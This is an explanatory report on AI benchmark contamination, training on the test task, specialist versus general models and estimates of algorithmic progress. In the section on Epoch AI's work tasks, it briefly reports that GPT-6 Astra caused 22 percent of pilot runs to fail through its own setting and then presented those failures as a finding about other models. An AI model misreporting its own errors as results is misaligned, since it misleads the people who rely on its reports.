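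A detailed prompt of 2,700 words raised the best general models' scores by 1 to 3 points, which made them about as accurate as Airbnb's specialist model. They were still far too slow, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900 milliseconds, compared with 35 for Airbnb's model. At Airbnb's volume, they also cost about a hundred times as much. But a company with fewer than 15 to 30 requests a minute would pay less for either general model than for renting its own graphics card.

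### Why some leads last

Specialist models have held the shortest leads on public tests in broad fields. Anyone can collect medical exam questions or solutions to programming contests, and developers of general models have strong reasons to do so. Programming also has no point at which a model is good enough, because users move on to harder tasks as soon as the easier ones work. Composer 2.5 reached the level of the best general models just as Cursor was preparing a model with ten times the compute.

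Private data gives a specialist model more protection, but that protection is limited because a company can give a general model the same information through a prompt or a search tool, as Bridgewater did with its expert instructions. Training works better when the information is hard to look up or explain. Lorica gives the example of C3 AI, a business software company whose programming framework doesn't appear in public training data. General models passed 11 percent of its coding tests when they could look up documents. With agents and further tools they passed about 60 percent, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI trained its own model instead, and has repeated the process on five generations of base models as stronger ones appeared.

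A specialist model can also keep its lead if its task is narrow and stable. Once Airbnb's filter is accurate enough, a more intelligent model could improve it only a little, so Airbnb can keep using the old one. If the rules changed every week, the company would have to keep collecting new examples and retraining. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a general model with a good prompt for tasks that change like this.

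Cost and speed are probably the most durable advantages of specialist models. A general model contains knowledge that Airbnb's filter doesn't need, and its users pay for the extra computation with every request. General models are getting cheaper, so the hundred-to-one ratio may not last. But developers can also fine-tune newer small models, and a model that does one job should remain cheaper than an equally accurate general model.

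These advantages help the companies that have them, but they mostly reduce the computation needed to run a model, not to train one. All four companies started from another developer's open model, and they will also need better base models to renew their leads as general models improve.

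## Higher scores and wider ability

Many of the specialist models' leads were a few points on a benchmark, often in tests run by the company selling the model. The argument's third premise is that these gains reflect real ability, not only higher scores. The best evidence against taking scores at face value comes from general models. At equal training compute, newer models once seemed far better than older ones at exam questions and arithmetic word problems, but their lead disappeared when researchers gave all the models the same practice. Models do learn from practice, but what they learn often helps only on tasks very similar to the practice material.

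### Leaks, near-copies, practice and ability

A benchmark score can rise because the test questions leaked into the training data, because the data contained paraphrases of them, because the model was trained on that kind of task, or because it gained an ability that carries over to new work.

Leaks are the easiest to recognise. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 published its training data, and outside researchers who searched it found word-for-word copies of 70 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* tested the effect of leaks by adding copies of the MATH benchmark to the pretraining text of small and large models. A single copy was enough to bring the loss below what the scaling law predicts for clean text with unlimited compute. Training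 for longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

Long solutions were exponentially harder to memorise than short ones. If a model recalls each token with 99 percent reliability, it will recite a 10-token answer about 90 percent of the time but a 300-token solution about 5 percent. Leaked answers should therefore inflate multiple-choice scores more than scores on problems that need a long written solution.

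Developers can write new questions to guard against test material leaking into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have read about those flaws during training, OpenAI also built a new version of the test covering flaws from June to August 2026.

Near-copies are harder to find, because the usual filters look for long runs of identical words. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. Olmo 3's training data included a different program that does the same job. The exercise is common, so this could happen without anyone copying the test. A search of 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data found at least one near-copy for every MBPP problem,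 and for 76 percent of the problems in a test drawn from Codeforces.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, coined the term "training on the test task" for giving models practice for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The developers of Qwen 1.5, for example, added instructions and responses to its pretraining text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its pretraining text as questions and answers. Google and Meta were subtler with Gemma and Llama 3. They chose the mix of pretraining data partly by how well models trained on each candidate mix scored on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider any of this cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it.

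At Epoch AI, some of a model's ability has carried over to everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI therefore dropped that task from its tests and now partly automates it in daily work.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's word problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. To compare models at equal compute, they fitted this formula:

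A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU because each question has four options. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

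That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. If an older model scored 40 percent on GSM8K, the formula would predict about 59 percent for a newer model trained with no more compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

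The table gives this result and two checks on it, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, lettered options | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
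| Newer and older models, lettered options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

In one check, the researchers used only older models and trained some copies on the practice material for a single pass. Those copies outscored the others by slightly more than newer models outscore older ones. Further fine-tuning of both groups closed the gap, so the correction can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

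The other check used ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Both normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear lead in that form, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since the questions were the same in both forms. Without listed options, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so they were better at multiple choice without clearly knowing more.

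Practice can also distort comparisons between developers. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After it, all three families scored nearly the same at a given level of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results on five harder benchmarks and for 36 other models already tuned to follow instructions or chat.

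### Narrow progress or powerful practice

One reading is that much of the apparent progress in efficiency was narrow. The researchers measured how much newer models had raised the best score at each level of compute. After the correction, this improvement was about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on benchmark scores may therefore credit better methods for gains that came mainly from training on more relevant data.

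The other reading is that a little practice has a large effect on scores. Three passes through the practice material came to about 90 million tokens for MMLU and 600 million for GSM8K. For a model like Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, the MMLU practice adds less than 0.005 percent to the training compute and the GSM8K practice about 0.03 percent. Without practice, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at around 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one twenty-third as much.

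Both readings are correct, but they matter differently on the two tests. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, but the models had mostly learned how to handle lettered options. A gain "worth 23 times the compute" is of no use to someone who wants a model that knows more law. GSM8K is harder to judge. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the expected form of an answer, and giving every model the same fine-tuning removes both advantages. Some of the 19 points may well have been real ability that older models could acquire with little extra compute.

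Larger training runs still produced better models after equal fine-tuning, and their advantage became easier to see. Among older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63 percent of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95 percent after it. Fine-tuning brings a model's scores closer to what its pretraining supports, but it doesn't appear to remove the need for that pretraining.

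The correction also did not remove the newer models' advantage in running costs. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of training compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

### Practising on the test without its answers

Equal fine-tuning needs suitable practice material, and the choice of material can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some fields, such as clinical diagnosis, have no practice set, so experts would have to write one.

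Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which is enough to teach it the answer format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing their answers. It makes 32 attempts at each question, and training rewards those that reach the most common answer. This works for the same reason as Minerva's voting. Models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of the 500 MATH problems scored almost as well on the other half, so they weren't simply memorising answers.

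The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and to versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After every model had the same practice, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of those versions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. On the MATH problems, the base model scored 0.6 percent and the reinforcement-trained version scored 50.0 percent. After practice, they scored 40.5 and 46.3 percent.

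DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written reasoning of the much larger R1, was an exception and kept its lead. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. The lead might have been larger without Wang and Heckel's limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, since models of this kind usually write long answers.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. This is a little stronger than their experiment supports. Their correction is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the method other groups had used to make many of the versions they tested. When the base model catches up, it may have learned the same thing as the other versions, only faster. Most of the scores from before the correction also come from other groups' papers, which used different test settings. The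 result is more convincing as evidence that most of the gain requires little training, since a few hundred steps were enough to recover it.

The method also showed how far an unfamiliar format can push a model's score below its actual ability. On a benchmark of hospital cases, the smallest Gemma 3 model rose from 21.9 percent, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3 percent, and a medical version of Gemma rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the level of the doctors in an earlier study. However, the models received all the test results at once, whereas a doctor has to decide which tests to order.

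A developer who compared a new medical model with a base model that lacked the extra medical training could easily mistake familiarity with such a benchmark for medical knowledge. Jeong and colleagues reduced this risk in their comparison by choosing the best prompt for each model.

Voting can also reinforce mistakes, because a unanimous wrong answer earns the full reward. When Wang and Heckel left out the single solved example, a small Qwen model learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93 percent of its responses. The method doesn't suit programming either, since two correct programs can look quite different. On GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing a model directly, while fine-tuning on a practice set took 32 times as long.

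### Whether training in one field helps in another

Training on benchmark questions can improve a model's performance on new questions from the same benchmark, on a different benchmark in the same field, or in another field. The researchers who searched Olmo 3's data also tested the first two. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on half of a benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5.

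On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, training on reworded versions of 125 questions raised accuracy from 66 to about 86 percent. The gain was just as large on the half of the questions the model hadn't trained on. It didn't carry over to True Detective, another benchmark of mystery stories, where the score stayed at 28 to 29 percent. Some of the gain probably came from learning Claude's way of reasoning, since a better teacher model produced a larger gain.

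Training on exact copies of half the problems in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, raised the score on that half from 46 to 63 percent, but it barely helped on the other half and didn't help on HumanEval, a similar benchmark. Training on reworded versions raised scores on both halves to about 54 percent and on HumanEval from 55 to 67 percent. The tests were small, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, but the contrast suggests varied practice is more likely to teach a usable skill. However, training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles produced almost no gain, even on ZebraLogic.

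In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other kinds of work. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone, in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning spread to other fields, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often caused the model to lose general abilities.

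Their explanation is that fine-tuning changed the model's internal patterns and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. This fits Thede and colleagues' account, in which larger changes cause more forgetting. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model already makes, so it is likely to change the model less. The training method can therefore matter as much as the subject.

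How much targeted data helps also depends on the subject. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Models easily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those fields. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three. Models trained on all six fields, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, beat the best comparable open models by 7.9 and 6.7 percent across 17 tests.

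If that explanation is right, a field gains from training elsewhere mainly when the base model's pretraining data already includes a lot of text about it. This is a problem for the premise that developers can repeat domain training across many fields. Fields with little pretraining text need the most help and are the least likely to get it from training in mathematics or programming. A developer would have to build problems and checks for each of them.

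### General models are uneven too

Even the largest models do not improve equally in every field. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the scores were:

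| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 (a record) | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

The differences are small, and Epoch AI's scores shift over time. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points higher than in September. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first overall on their separate test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology, but did poorly in software engineering.

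The uneven results suggest that developers' choices about what to train on still matter at the largest scale, because if compute alone determined ability, the same model should lead in most fields. The results aren't enough to tell how much these choices matter, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how it divides its training between fields.

Benchmark scores also leave out much of what makes a model useful at work. Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that a manager would have rejected all of those outputs or sent them back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work is automated.

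In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to learn from but produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at work that required judgment.

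*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on the Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

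The 17-point difference is large, but it comes from a small test. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, it would be roughly equivalent to one model meeting every requirement on two tasks where the other met none. The work also comes from a single research organisation. Still, someone choosing between the two models by their index scores would have had no reason to expect a difference that large.

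Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has the same limit, so developers can most easily train the abilities that benchmarks already measure. Designing a clear chart or recognising a flawed experiment is harder to reward automatically, so training for either may require people to judge the attempts.

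## How past progress divides between compute, methods and data

Giving older and newer models equal training on the task removed almost all of the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, so part of what looks like better methods is probably more relevant training data. Forecasters need to know how far this holds for AI progress in general. Domain training would have to replace the main source of past gains if that source was compute, but would continue what developers already do if it was methods and data. Several groups have tried to measure how much each contributed, and their headline results seem to contradict each other.

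### Two ways to estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress usually means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Despite the name, it includes the effect of better data. Researchers can't observe it directly, so most infer it from released models.

One way to measure the combined contribution of methods and data is to pick a test score and track how quickly the lowest training compute needed to reach it falls. If the first model to score 60 percent on a test used 10²² FLOP and another reached that score two years later with 10²¹, the compute required halved about every seven months.

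The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the score chosen. In image classification, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 5.4 months at 84 percent and 0.7 months at 88 percent. Few models reach the highest scores, so one efficient model can make the trend very steep. In an extreme example from Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

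The other way is to fit a scaling law with a time term. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on two standard collections of text. They extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. The new terms, q_N and q_D, measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from half the text. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year.

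Epoch AI's summary of the work attributes most of the improvement, 60 to 95 percent, to more compute and training data, and the other 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms. The Transformer design was worth almost two years of average algorithmic progress, and the Chinchilla rule 8 to 16 months.

### What the time term can hide

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that they aren't, and that they choose how far to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

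If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit underestimates algorithmic progress. The dataset doesn't record the quality of their methods, so the fit attributes their good results to the amount of text. The fit overestimates algorithmic progress if developers with good methods feel less need to scale up. Whitfill imagines Anthropic beating xAI with a modest amount of data and seeing no reason to use more.

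There is some evidence that this estimate of the rate of progress is too high. β sets how quickly more text lowers the loss. It was about 0.37 in experiments that held methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the estimated rate nine times too high. With a β of 0.37, compute requirements would have halved every six years instead of every eight months.

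Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. In simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on whether better methods coincided with more data or less. Ho has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

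A later estimate avoids part of the problem. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then measured the value of compute within families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that differences in method couldn't distort it:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. But only three families had enough data. Their central estimates were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was 1 to 50.

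Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most published estimates, partly because it includes training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. An improvement of several times a year seems likely, but a forecast that depends on the exact figure is poorly supported.

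### Methods that pay off at scale

OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, V3's methods and data would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two networks don't look very different. One explanation is that a few changes in method help more as training runs grow.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models with old and new methods. They started with small models, removing individual improvements from a modern Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Removing any single improvement increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 4, and most of the improvements made very little difference. Even going back to an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used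 before the Transformer, increased the compute needed by only a factor of 6.3.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the gap widened. It was 6.3 times at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, one whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the training run. The reason is that the two kinds of network have different scaling laws. In the revised version of November 2026, the removable loss falls with compute C as follows:

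Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Setting the two equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, so it multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. It is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 15-fold at 10¹⁶ and 3,000-fold at 10²².

The benefit of the Chinchilla rule also grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, so developers who followed their rule moved further from the best balance between model size and data as their budgets grew. The mistake wasted little compute in the small runs they studied. The paper calculates that correcting it is equivalent to a less than 10-fold increase in compute for most budgets up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the benefit keeps growing beyond that.

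In the first version of the paper, these two changes and several smaller ones made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700, which, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else, or 9 percent a year. In the revised version, the total falls to 3,360, but the same two changes still account for most of it.

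Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with a 22,000-fold gain, which they derive from the eight-month halving time, and conclude that they can explain most of it. The match may be less close than it looks, because eleven full years at that rate, about 2.8 times a year, would give a roughly 90,000-fold gain.

The totals also extrapolate across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute, from LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to training at 10²² or more. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total for 2023 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The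 size of the Transformer's advantage at the frontier is therefore a guess, but the advantage was growing within the measured range.

### Progress that appears without new ideas

Scale-dependence undermines the usual way of separating methods from compute, which is to credit methods with whatever compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of the problem. Let T be training compute, A the quality of methods and

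capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the level of available methods, A, is 100 and compute, T, is 10. There is only enough compute to use methods up to a level of 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and better methods would make no difference. If T rises to 100 and A stays the same, capability becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher who assumed that capability is simply methods times compute would divide each result by T, get 10 and then 100, and report a tenfold improvement in methods, even though no new methods had been invented.

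The measured rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. Extrapolating the 63 percent rate therefore predicts gains over LSTMs, which Transformers have largely replaced.

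Compute and methods are therefore not simple substitutes. If developers had stopped scaling in 2017, they would still have had the Transformer but missed most of its benefit.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used released models instead of new experiments. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, and fitted this formula:

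log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures improvements that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, so shared progress over that time had the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute.

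Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores, and almost half remained after accounting for compute, shared progress and developer. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B led the first period and GPT-4.5 led the last, and the log-odds rose by 2.5 between them. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its estimated compute implied.

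That conclusion relies on a doubtful estimate. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website's estimates of the model's size and training data. This figure is more than four times Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year and a half later. If GPT-4.5 instead took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same formula would attribute 1.9 of the 2.5 to compute, which is still three-quarters of the gain. The researchers also repeated the analysis without any estimates from that website, and compute remained the main factor.

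Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The least compute that any major developer needed to score 15 percent, after a correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50. Efficiency also varied widely between developers. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Microsoft's figure is probably so high in large part because the formula doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic training text for its Phi models.

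Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile from the same developer. On the hardest MATH problems, the ratio was 186, and shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute rather than a 7.5-fold one. The wider spread fits the evidence from Minerva and later models that targeted training is especially effective in mathematics.

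These ratios don't isolate the effect of domain training. A model can score unusually high because its developer trained it on similar questions. Many models on the leaderboard are also further-trained versions of the same few hundred base models. Mertens and colleagues usually count only the tokens used to train the base model, so any gains from later training look like efficiency.

### Better data against better methods

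A 2026 experiment on small models directly separated data from methods, which neither Mertens and colleagues nor Gundlach and colleagues did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text, and trained models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The oldest text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose creators had trained a classifier to pick out useful pages.

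The models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and the tests were ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

Multiplying the two figures would give 44, but replacing both at once improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The compute savings from better data and better recipes therefore overlapped. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a mixture that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, presumably because its specialised text was of little use on tests written in ordinary English. "Better" data here therefore means data that suits these benchmarks, and The Pile might have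 beaten OpenWebText on a test of patent law.

The factor of 12 probably doesn't apply to frontier models. Small models have little capacity for irrelevant text, and Mohri and colleagues found that raw web text overtook filtered text as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best web collection was about ten times as efficient as older ones, but most common collections were within a factor of three of each other. Results from small runs also understate the benefit of methods meant to keep very large runs from failing.

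Beren Millidge, a researcher at Zyphra, argues that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. As Ho describes the argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. The networks have changed little. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better.

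The argument is plausible, especially for benchmark scores, but how much developers spend doesn't show how much ability they gain. Ho accepts that data matters a lot but doubts that it explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast progress. Qwen3's training text was better than Llama 2's, but there was also much more of it, so even that comparison mixes the effect of better data with that of more compute.

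If Millidge is right, domain training is more a narrower version of the usual path of progress than an alternative to it. That supports the argument's first premise, but it offers less support for the premise that developers can repeat the gains across many fields, because somebody has to find or pay for suitable data in each one.

### Why the results can all be true

The studies asked different questions:

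| Study | Measure of progress | Training compute | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Released models | 2012–2023 | Compute needed halves every 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | Up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, then extrapolated | 2012–2023 | Two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Released models | 2022–2025 | Compute explains 80–90% at the frontier |
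| Recipes and text compared | Ten easy benchmarks | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 12.0 times from data, 3.7 from methods |

The measure of progress affects how much credit data can get. Adding worked mathematics problems to the training data may not lower the loss on a fixed text at all, but it could raise a benchmark score a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data.

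The choice of years matters just as much, because the standard recipe in 2019 was already a Transformer, and a comparison that starts there leaves out the biggest change in method. The 2026 experiment also chose the best model size for every recipe, which removes the gain from the Chinchilla rule. With both of these scale-dependent changes excluded, a modest factor of 3.7 for methods is about what one would expect. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller factor, about 1.3, when they compared a modern Transformer with a version that lacked four later improvements.

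Mertens and colleagues' percentages depend on how much each input changed. Shared progress worth 7.5 times the compute in under two years is fast, and it looks small only because they compare it with a 5,000-fold increase in compute, which is probably an overestimate. Their formula may also count the benefit of methods that work best in large runs as a benefit of compute, while Gundlach and colleagues count the same kind of benefit as progress in methods. Either choice is valid, since a developer needs both the method and the compute to get that benefit.

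### Doubts about the headline rates

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, better learning algorithms have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. On this view, the eight-month halving time for the compute needed to reach a given performance mostly reflects growing gains from the Transformer.

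Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. Some of that improvement may be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Its engineers then restore the share to 60 percent. The company could describe this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but anyone who counts the new chips at the usual 60 percent has already included that gain. Such gains are also limited, since no company can use more than 100 percent of its chips' capacity.

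As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model from the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from software tuned to the hardware
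- 8 times from better data

The factors are guesses, and other combinations would fit as well. But these factors show that a cost can halve every nine months even if algorithms improve much less than fourfold a year.

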